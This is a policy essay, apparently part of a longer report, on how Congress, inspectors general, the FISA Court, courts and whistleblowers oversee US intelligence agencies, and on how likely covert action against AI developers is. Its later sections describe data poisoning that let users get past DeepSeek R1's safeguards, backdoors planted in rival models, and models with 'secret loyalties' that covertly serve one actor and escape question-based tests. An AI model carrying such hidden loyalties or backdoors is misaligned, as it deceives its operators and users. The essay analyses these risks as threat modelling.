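Congress can achieve more when it wants something simple and the president needs its votes. Senator Warner told NPR that Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, was the kind of person who would turn the intelligence agencies against the public (McDaniel, 2026, *Trump nominates Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*). On 11 June the House refused to extend Section 702, and later that day Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton for the post. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees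 supported the choice, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump nominates U.S. attorney Jay Clayton as DNI*. The timing suggests that the dispute over Section 702 influenced Trump, although some Republicans had also objected to Pulte. But Pulte kept the job until the Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July.

The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reported that Congress otherwise paid little attention to the state of the agencies in 2025 and 2026. In that time the administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers, including at least two analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard cut her office's staff by about 40%.

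That will probably change in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 250 of 435 House seats and 54 of 100 Senate seats, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, told Reuters that he would investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts had censored themselves. His inquiry will also cover covert work abroad and the agencies' ties to contractors. Senate Democrats will run the confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies, according to DiMolfetta's *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy* (2026).

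The new chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, but they cannot make the administration comply without a court case that might last years. The White House counsel has warned the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Committees have more influence over a programme that needs new money or a new law, but an agency that tests AI models under voluntary agreements may need neither.

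### Inspectors general and government lawyers

An inspector general investigates one agency from the inside and reports both to its head and to Congress. The CIA's inspector general could establish what happened on the Senate committee's network because he could question the people responsible. But to protect vital national security interests, the CIA's director may forbid an investigation, as long as he tells the intelligence committees why.

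In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* described these firings as part of a wave of chaotic dismissals that federal judges thought were probably illegal. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

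The remaining offices still criticise the agencies. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had followed the rules on 98.6% of its searches for Americans in Section 702 data during the year to April. He also found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff and about to be merged into another division, and he would not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past", according to IBTimes UK. But the president can easily dismiss inspectors general, which gives them a reason to be careful about which subjects they investigate.

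Government lawyers often see a plan before it is carried out, so they can prevent abuses that an inspector general could only report afterwards, but their record is mixed. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that waterboarding was not torture, and the CIA relied on this advice. In March 2004 the office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, concluded that part of the NSA's post-September 11 surveillance programme was unlawful. He and other senior officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme.

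Goldsmith succeeded because the president could not easily risk mass resignations in an election year. A president who doesn't mind losing his lawyers can replace them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers in the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Military lawyers would have to advise on a secret cyber operation against a foreign AI laboratory, and they would probably raise fewer objections if they took Hegseth's remark seriously.

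### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot give orders, but it has done useful work. In January 2014 it reported that the NSA had no sound legal basis for collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Congress ended that programme the following year.

The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. On 21 January 2025 the White House told its three Democrats to resign or face dismissal. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused, were dismissed and sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The three departures left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. LeBlanc and Felten argued in their complaint that Trump removed them only to deprive the board of a quorum.

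Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit suspended his order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the judges reasoned that Congress had written no limit on dismissal into the board's statute, and that courts infer such limits only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the board only analyses and advises.

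The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 for him and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The court left room for Congress to protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains.

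An advisory board has a better claim to that exception than a regulator does, but LeBlanc and Felten must first show that Congress meant to protect them from being fired. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 their lawyer pointed out to the appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. No ruling was known by early December.

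A win for LeBlanc and Felten would probably not restore the quorum. According to Walton's order, LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could serve no later than January 2026. That would leave only two members, LeBlanc and Williams. The president would have to nominate at least one more and the Senate confirm them, and there is no public sign that either has happened.

The board's staff still publish reports under a policy for periods without a quorum. In their April 2026 report on Section 702, they praised the programme and expressed concern that the FBI might be running too few searches for information about Americans. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", after Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board answered that the policy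 dated from October 2024, when it had a quorum. That shows the staff were entitled to publish, but not that anyone who disagreed with Williams had a say in the conclusions.

Even a full board might not look at AI developers. Its statute concerns efforts to protect the country from terrorism, so the board could examine an AI model that the FBI used to pick out terrorism suspects. An NSA test of a developer's hacking tool would be much harder to bring under that statute.

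### The FISA Court hears mainly one side

The chief justice selects the FISA Court's 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. The judges can refuse to let surveillance begin, a power that neither the intelligence committees nor the inspectors general have. They seldom use it, and rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012.

That figure makes the court look more passive than it is. Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that over a three-month period the government had substantially changed about 24% of its applications after the court raised questions. The court can also reject a whole method, as it did in its unpublished March 2026 opinion on search filters.

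The judges have more trouble with facts, because nobody represents the target. Between October 2016 and June 2017 they approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer admitted to altering an email. The judges could not have known, because they saw only what the FBI chose to show them. If the FBI asked to watch an engineer it suspected of stealing model weights, the court would hear the FBI's explanation of his downloads but not the engineer's.

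Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint an outsider, known as an amicus, to argue the other side or explain technology. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that one amicus warned the court that vetting travellers with Section 702 data could expose Americans' identities. The court then limited what the NSA could share. An amicus who understood machine learning could give a similar warning in a case about chatbot conversations. But an amicus normally argues about rules and has no client who can help check the facts.

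Much of what an agency might do to an AI project never reaches the FISA Court. Its judges do not review covert action, most surveillance outside the United States, or anything a company gives voluntarily. If a developer lets the NSA test an unreleased model, for example, no judge examines the arrangement.

### Suing over secret surveillance

People who suspect secret surveillance can also sue in the ordinary courts, but they must first show that it harmed them. In 2008 Amnesty International, other groups, lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702. They said they often spoke to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target, and now had to travel abroad to talk to them safely. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. The majority held that future harm must be "certainly impending", and that plaintiffs could not create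 an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance that might not exist. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was as likely as most things people sensibly expect to happen.

The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would learn if prosecutors used evidence from the programme, and could then challenge it. But prosecutors had not been telling them. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013.

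A plaintiff who can show harm may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized the modern form of this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the accident report, and the justices, without reading the report, upheld the Air Force's refusal to release it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed no important secrets about the equipment on board.

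The state secrets privilege can end a case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its searches of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of surveillance to justify a trial, but dismissed the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

An older rule bars lawsuits over secret spying agreements. William Lloyd's estate claimed that Abraham Lincoln had hired him in 1861 to spy in the South for $200 a month, and that the government had repaid only his expenses. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court rejected the claim because a lawsuit would expose a contract both sides had meant to keep secret. The court applied the rule again in 2005 to a couple who said the CIA had broken a promise to support them after they spied for it.

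The courts have good reason to protect some secrets, because a plaintiff could otherwise sue an agency mainly to discover whom it was watching. But the privilege protects an unlawful operation as effectively as a lawful one, and the agency that may have broken the law decides when to ask for it.

### An AI developer suspects secret interference

Suppose training runs at an American developer keep failing, and its engineers discover that someone has altered the training data. They suspect an American intelligence agency.

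The developer is better placed than Amnesty was, because it has already lost time and money. Its main problem is showing who was responsible. Its engineers might recognise a hacking tool that the NSA once used, but that would prove little. In 2017 unknown people published one such tool, EternalBlue, and North Korean hackers soon used it to attack computers around the world. A judge might dismiss the case before the developer could demand any records from the agency.

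If the case survived that stage, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege and refuse to confirm or deny that any operation took place. The developer could learn nothing from this refusal, because an innocent agency might also refuse. If agencies denied only false accusations, their refusal to deny an accusation would reveal that it was true.

The *Totten* rule would matter if the developer had secretly agreed to help. For example, an agency might have promised to pay for a specially altered model and then used its access to copy the company's research. The developer could not easily sue without revealing the secret agreement, and a court would probably refuse to hear the case. A company that wants an enforceable agreement with an intelligence agency should insist on one it can acknowledge publicly.

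The developer would be in a stronger position if it received a formal order, because it could challenge a Section 702 directive before the FISA Court without having to prove that the directive existed.

In most other situations, the developer would do better to take its logs to an inspector general or the staff of the intelligence committees. It would not have to prove its suspicion first, and cleared investigators could ask the agency questions that a judge might not let the developer ask. But the investigators would not have to tell the developer what they found, and if they found an operation, they might be unable to disclose it.

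### Whistleblowers inside the agencies

An intelligence employee or contractor who sees a serious abuse may report it to an inspector general as an "urgent concern". Under a 1998 law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for protecting secrets.

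The whistleblower process worked in 2019, though not smoothly. A CIA officer complained on 12 August that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees for weeks before handing it over. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 he dismissed the inspector general.

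A more recent complaint took longer to reach Congress. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence employee had filed a complaint about Gabbard in May 2025 and that Congress had still not received it. The employee's lawyer blamed Gabbard's office for the delay, and her office denied this. Congressional leaders saw the complaint soon after the report. An operation against an AI training run could begin and end during a delay that long.

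The law forbids agencies from punishing whistleblowers, including contractors, but whistleblowers mostly have to seek help from inspectors general rather than courts. They may also need a lawyer with a security clearance, which the president can try to take away. In March 2025, Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who represents many whistleblowers. A judge restored it in December, and the government's appeal depends partly on whether courts may review such decisions, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

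In November 2026, an appeals court declined to reconsider a ruling that CIA officers could appeal against dismissals allegedly connected to their work on diversity programmes, according to Varona (2026), in *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*. Officers may be more willing to object if they know they can appeal, although the ruling does not concern whistleblowing.

### Employees of AI companies

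An engineer at an AI company who discovers an agency's hidden change to a model is less likely to have clear protection. She may count as an intelligence contractor if she works on a contract with the NSA, but may not if her employer gives the NSA access under a voluntary agreement. She may also have signed an agreement not to discuss her employer's business. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it and warned them that they could lose their shares if they refused.

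Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who maintains the data centre might not be protected.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a substantial danger to public safety or national security. They could report to their employer, a federal agency or Congress. If a company punished an employee for reporting, the employee could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for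 reinstatement and double back pay. A confidentiality agreement could not remove these rights.

The bill is not known to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would protect the job of an engineer who finds a secret government operation, but it would not necessarily keep her out of prison if she revealed classified information to someone not entitled to it. She would be safest going to a member of an intelligence committee or an inspector general, but she might not know the secrecy rules well enough to choose correctly.

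### Leaks to the press

Journalists exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance in 2005, PRISM in 2013 and Britain's order to Apple in 2025. Without leaks, the public might not have learned of any of them for many years. Official overseers had been active in at least some of these cases, but their staff could not speak publicly.

Leaking is a poor safeguard, however. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes no exception for people who reveal wrongdoing. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to inspectors general and congressional staff about waste and illegal surveillance before he spoke to a newspaper. The government charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped those charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Leakers can also do real damage, since they usually cannot judge which details would expose an agent or help a foreign spy.

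Reporters have less protection than they did a few years ago. In April 2025 the Justice Department cancelled a policy that had stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in most leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, during an investigation of a government contractor. Journalists also need to understand leaked material before they can report on it. They can easily explain a stolen slide that names nine internet companies, but they would need experts to test a file of altered model weights before they could tell readers what it showed.

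### Changes that would help with AI

Congress could strengthen its oversight by giving the intelligence committees their own cleared specialists in machine learning. The Senate committee set a precedent in the late 1990s when it formed a group of outside technical advisers. Specialists could ask, for example, how an agency had tested a claim that corrupted data would not spread to other users' systems. The usual objection is that each extra person might leak. Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because Congress cannot pay what frontier developers pay, so the specialists may come from those companies or hope to join them. They would need to give up their shares and stay out of decisions about former employers. The Gang of Eight would also have to end its custom of hearing about the most sensitive operations without staff.

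Publishing the threshold for a covered frontier model would let developers and the public see what kind of model the NSA wanted to examine. The NSA could publish only a general description and give the intelligence committees the full threshold, so that developers couldn't design models to fall just below it. It could also tell the committees each time it changed the threshold and why. That would make it harder for the NSA to widen its access without anyone outside the executive branch noticing.

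Congress could also require agencies to report every agreement that gives them access to a developer's unreleased models, weights or user data. Agencies might object that companies would be less willing to help if they feared exposure, as Snider did when the Church Committee wanted to name the telegraph companies. Publishing only the number of agreements might not protect the companies, because there are so few frontier developers that foreign spies could guess most of the names from a total of five. Reporting to the committees in secret would avoid both problems, but Congress would have to rely on the agencies to report honestly.

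Such a rule would be most useful if it required each agreement to be in writing, state what the agency may do with its access, and expire after a year unless both sides renewed it. During SHAMROCK, an annual renewal would have made someone ask whether the NSA was still copying only foreign governments' telegrams. But the rule would not help a developer that had made no agreement and did not know an agency was inside its network.

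## How likely is covert action against AI projects?

American agencies almost certainly spy on foreign AI projects already, since Memorandum 11 requires the DNI to make such collection a priority. Sabotage of those projects is less certain, though the agencies will have more reason to attempt it as AI becomes more important to weapons. The US government is much less likely to sabotage an American company, because officials have easier ways to get what they want. They are more likely to cooperate secretly with a developer or pressure it privately, as the NSA did with the telegraph companies.

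### Why people expect it

High stakes give a government a motive for covert action, but they also make it more afraid of what happens if the operation goes wrong. People who expect covert action usually start by arguing that if superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, almost any operation to stop a rival from building it would seem worthwhile. Stuxnet supports this argument, because two presidents took considerable risks to delay a bomb that Iran had not built. The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in 1964 is evidence against it.

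Precedent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of secret operations cannot show how often agencies choose secrecy. The NSA often acted openly on cryptography, and it promoted Dual_EC_DRBG after the government had relaxed export controls on cryptography. The FBI turned to COINTELPRO partly because court rulings had limited what it could do openly, and the CIA bought Crypto AG to reach foreign governments over which it had no legal power. These cases suggest that agencies are most likely to act covertly where their powers to act openly fail or do not apply.

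AI projects are also vulnerable because an attacker has few targets to hit. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and took former special forces operators to inspect an AI data centre. One operator thought a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months, and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris removed the method from their report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Such an attack would be obvious, so the attacker could hide only its identity.

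The number of people who understand a project may shrink too. Harris and Harris expect that as AI systems take over more of the research, a handful of people could control a developer's most advanced work. An agency would then need to recruit or deceive fewer people, and fewer colleagues could notice.

### How long six programmes stayed secret

Exposure is a useful safeguard only if it comes in time. The table shows how many years passed between the start of six well-known programmes and their public exposure.

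| Programme | Start | Exposure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 |
| Crypto AG, from its secret purchase | 1970 | 2020 | 50 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, from its publication as a standard | 2006 | 2013 | 7 |
| Stuxnet | 2006 | 2010 | 4 |
| PRISM | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |

In order, the intervals are 4, 6, 7, 15, 30 and 50 years. The median is halfway between the middle two:

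(7 + 15) / 2 = 11 years

Some of the dates are debatable, but the alternatives change the median little. The first detailed public account of the American role in Stuxnet appeared in 2012, and using that date leaves the median at 11. Dating the exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG to the 2007 talk that revealed the possible hidden key lowers the median to 10.5.

The choice of programmes is a much bigger problem, because it leaves out any that are still secret, and the true median may be far longer. The three programmes that began after 2000 were all exposed within seven years, but recent cases would look short even if nothing had changed, since a programme that began in 2006 and takes 30 years to emerge will not appear in any such table until 2036. Faster leaks might also explain the pattern, because one person can now copy thousands of files.

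These six are also famous, partly because several of them lasted so long. A less famous secret may come out much sooner. The British order to Apple, for example, reached the newspapers within about a month. The median is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical secret operation would last. But the table shows that large programmes can stay hidden for years, even when many people know something about them.

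AI changes a great deal in that time. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* cites the group's earlier work on whether computing power for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year until the end of the decade. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in four years, the shortest interval in the table, and about four million-fold in 11 years, though nobody has shown that the trend could last that long. AI's abilities, which are not the same as computing power, have also changed quickly. DeepSeek's surprise release in January 2025 came only 15 months before Anthropic's Mythos.

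An operation against a training run could therefore succeed, and the resulting models become obsolete, before anyone outside government heard about it. The cases support this argument for expecting covert action better than any other, but it shows only that an agency could get away with an operation, not that it would want to try.

### Why an agency would seldom need to sabotage an American company

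American AI developers already give the government much of what it might otherwise seek covertly. They sell it models, let officials test unreleased ones and report suspected spies to the FBI. This cooperation makes sabotage less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance of secrecy, since telegraph companies also cooperated with the NSA in Project SHAMROCK, which was kept secret.

Officials can also use their powers openly against a company that refuses to cooperate, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026. They would have a stronger motive for covert action if those powers were not enough, for example if they badly wanted to stop a domestic training run and Congress would not help.

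The law is a weaker obstacle than it appears. The CIA ran CHAOS for seven years despite a statutory ban, and today's stricter rules depend heavily on lawyers and inspectors general whom the president can dismiss.

It is also uncertain whether staff would leak. Burglars, not insiders, exposed COINTELPRO, and the Crypto AG engineers who noticed weak ciphers did not expose the company's owners. AI researchers may be less discreet, since they change employers often and work in an industry where people gossip. Several employees of frontier developers told Harris and Harris about poor security at their companies, but one former researcher also said that developers were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Three engineers could probably keep an operation secret, but it would probably come out if a whole research team had to ignore strange results.

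Agencies may not know enough about frontier models to alter one subtly. Harris and Harris reported in April 2025 that China might at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government did, because American agencies are not free to spy on the company. This argument is weaker now that the NSA has had access to frontier models since June 2026.

Causing damage also takes less skill than building a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. This gave users a way to get past the safeguards of the company's R1 model. An intelligence agency could do the same without access to the developer's network, though it could not be sure that the developer would train on the text or that the model would learn the intended behavior.

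The best reasons to think that domestic sabotage is unlikely are that the government can cooperate with developers or use its powers openly. These reasons depend on the government and the developer wanting roughly the same thing, or on the government being able to win an open dispute. A developer that refused to cooperate, stayed within the law and moved much faster than officials wanted would be at greater risk of sabotage.

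### Why foreign projects are more exposed

An American agency faces far fewer legal obstacles when its target is a Chinese laboratory, and it cannot expect Beijing's cooperation. Harris and Harris say that the United States must "actively delay" China's progress towards superintelligence, and that a national project would need offensive operations from the start. Much of the detail in their study is blacked out. It is good evidence that people close to the national security agencies favour sabotage, but it does not show that any president has approved any.

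Harris and Harris also say it might become necessary to plant backdoors in a rival's models, but warn that this could make the rival lose control of its AI or lead to rapid escalation. An agency that wanted only to delay a project might therefore prefer to damage its power supply, because the effects of a power failure are easier to predict than those of a backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in degrading each other's models yet, because they see no urgent race to AGI between the United States and China and AI is not yet essential to weapons. They expect this to change. Cyber Command's work to put commercial models on its most secret networks suggests that the change has begun. But the threat of retaliation will remain, and China could hurt the United States far more than Iran could. The cases give much stronger reason to expect spying on foreign projects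 than to expect regular sabotage.

### Whether the government will run a project of its own

A government that controlled the leading AI project would have little need to sabotage it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed, predicted such a takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to be "at the helm" within a few years and the leading developers to merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks himself. He called superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

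Dubach (2026) pointed out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that none of this had happened by 21 May 2026. Developers had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create such a project. Dubach called this conclusion provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run until 2028 or later.

Events since then fit gradual government control better. The research group Convergence Analysis predicted in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government would gain influence over developers through many separate measures rather than through ownership. The testing system, the export order and the September accord of 2026 all look like such measures. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how officials might go further. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services, as well as compel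 companies to accept defence orders. If the government used the Act to claim most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if every company stayed privately owned.

Gradual control reduces the need for sabotage, but it gives officials more opportunities for other kinds of secret influence. An employee who works beside government staff every day may not find it strange when one of them asks for an unusual change to a model.

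Supporters of a single project say it would be much faster. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2027 it could train AI at a scale otherwise expected around 2030, using a smaller share of the American economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling the companies' computers alone would save about a year. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues in response that armies depend on electricity, steel and the internet, yet governments did not have to take over those industries, and that large-scale nationalisation is costly and unnecessary. That argument is good if AI is an ordinary military supply, but weaker if one system could give its owner a decisive advantage, because a government might then refuse to be one customer among many.

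Harris and Harris favour a partnership between government and companies, probably overseen by the Energy Department. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including officials, doubted that the government could run the work well day to day. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about a national project. They rate it low risk for misuse by outsiders, because a single project could guard its technology more closely, but high risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule.

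### What the Manhattan Project shows about secrecy

The obvious model for a secret AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, yet most of Congress did not know what it was for. The Army hid the money in its general budget. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few House leaders about the project in February 1944 and a few senators that June.

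Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated military spending. In 1943 Stimson asked him to stop looking into the project's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and Truman agreed. Stimson gave him the full details only in April 1945, after Truman had become president.

The Army was much less successful against Soviet intelligence. Soviet agents had penetrated the project by 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. The Army's agents had posed as painters, gamblers and electricians to investigate suspects, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. An official history written in 1944 nevertheless concluded that they had prevented any substantial leak of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to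 the US* (2017).

Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, although Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about it. The same could easily happen with a secret AI project. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer already, though they rely largely on unnamed sources. If they are right, hiding an AI project from Congress would remove scrutiny at home without hiding the project from China, the rival that most worried officials.

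A modern project would also be harder to hide physically. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not conceal the energy use of a data centre built for superintelligence. Smaller sites may be easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which a large naval reactor could supply off the public grid.

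Investigators could also look for a hidden site by tracing chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and suggests that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. It concludes that hiding a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible.

Officials could hide a project's purpose more easily than its buildings. A company's known data centre would be good cover, because satellite images and electricity records cannot show which customer is using the machines or what a model is being trained to do. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. No president could hide that much spending in the Army's accounts, but a project that used private money and computers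 would need much less from Congress, which would then lose its strongest means of control.

### Models with secret loyalties

Covert action might also aim to control what a model does once people rely on it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate. Some people might refuse to join a coup, but AI systems doing the same jobs could obey whoever trained them. Davidson and colleagues were especially worried about secret loyalties built into AI systems, which could carry over into the models that armies and governments use.

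Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such models differ in how widely the loyalty applies and how much judgement they use. They range from a model that inserts a particular flaw into a program when given a code word to one that looks for any chance to help the actor and decides how. A model of the second kind that advises a minister might give honest help for months and then slant one memo about arms purchases.

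Researchers have already trained simple versions of secret loyalties into open-weight models, and these went undetected in tests that relied only on questioning the model. Kwon and colleagues also cite a widely used frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. Their description matches reports from July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions. The case shows that a model can favour one person's views, but not that anyone secretly trained it to do so.

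Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough to scheme on someone's behalf over a long period, but may be soon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the danger is greatest in government, because models now shape what policymakers read, draft and decide. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week.

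An intelligence agency might want a secretly loyal model because foreign governments would install it themselves, which is also why the CIA wanted Crypto AG. Officials who wanted to escape control at home could use the same technique against their own government, though the covert action law would not authorise this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies attack developers' systems to find weaknesses, much like those in Memorandum 11. These exercises could also teach the agencies how to tamper with each developer's models.

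Harris and Harris suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, as in parts of the nuclear chain of command. This would help most if at least one of them did not owe their job to the others. Otherwise, the same small group could approve both the secret training and the test meant to detect it.

### Signs that would change the estimate

Some useful signs appear before a programme becomes public. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers. Two years later, leaked documents showed what he meant. Yahoo built its secret email scanner in 2015, and its head of security resigned over it, according to Reuters. The public learned the reason only in 2016.

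| Sign | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Members of an intelligence committee hint at an AI programme they cannot describe | Raises it, for whichever target they seem to mean |
| Independent experts find advanced malicious software at an AI data centre | Raises it strongly for sabotage, though the sponsor may remain unknown |
| Security staff leave a developer after finding changes that nobody will explain | Raises it for secret cooperation at home |
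| A developer defies the government, wins in court and keeps training | Raises it for sabotage at home |
| Armed forces begin to depend on a rival country's best models for weapons design | Raises it for sabotage abroad |
| The White House publishes its testing framework and the number of access agreements | Lowers it for secret cooperation at home |
| Outside testers get full access to weights and training records and find nothing | Lowers it for altered models, but only modestly while tests remain unreliable |
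| The United States and China agree to inspect each other's largest projects | Lowers it for sabotage abroad |

The congressional inquiries planned for 2027 could also lower the estimate if investigators received original documents and spoke to technical staff, not only to agency heads. A brief statement that they had found nothing improper would be much weaker evidence.
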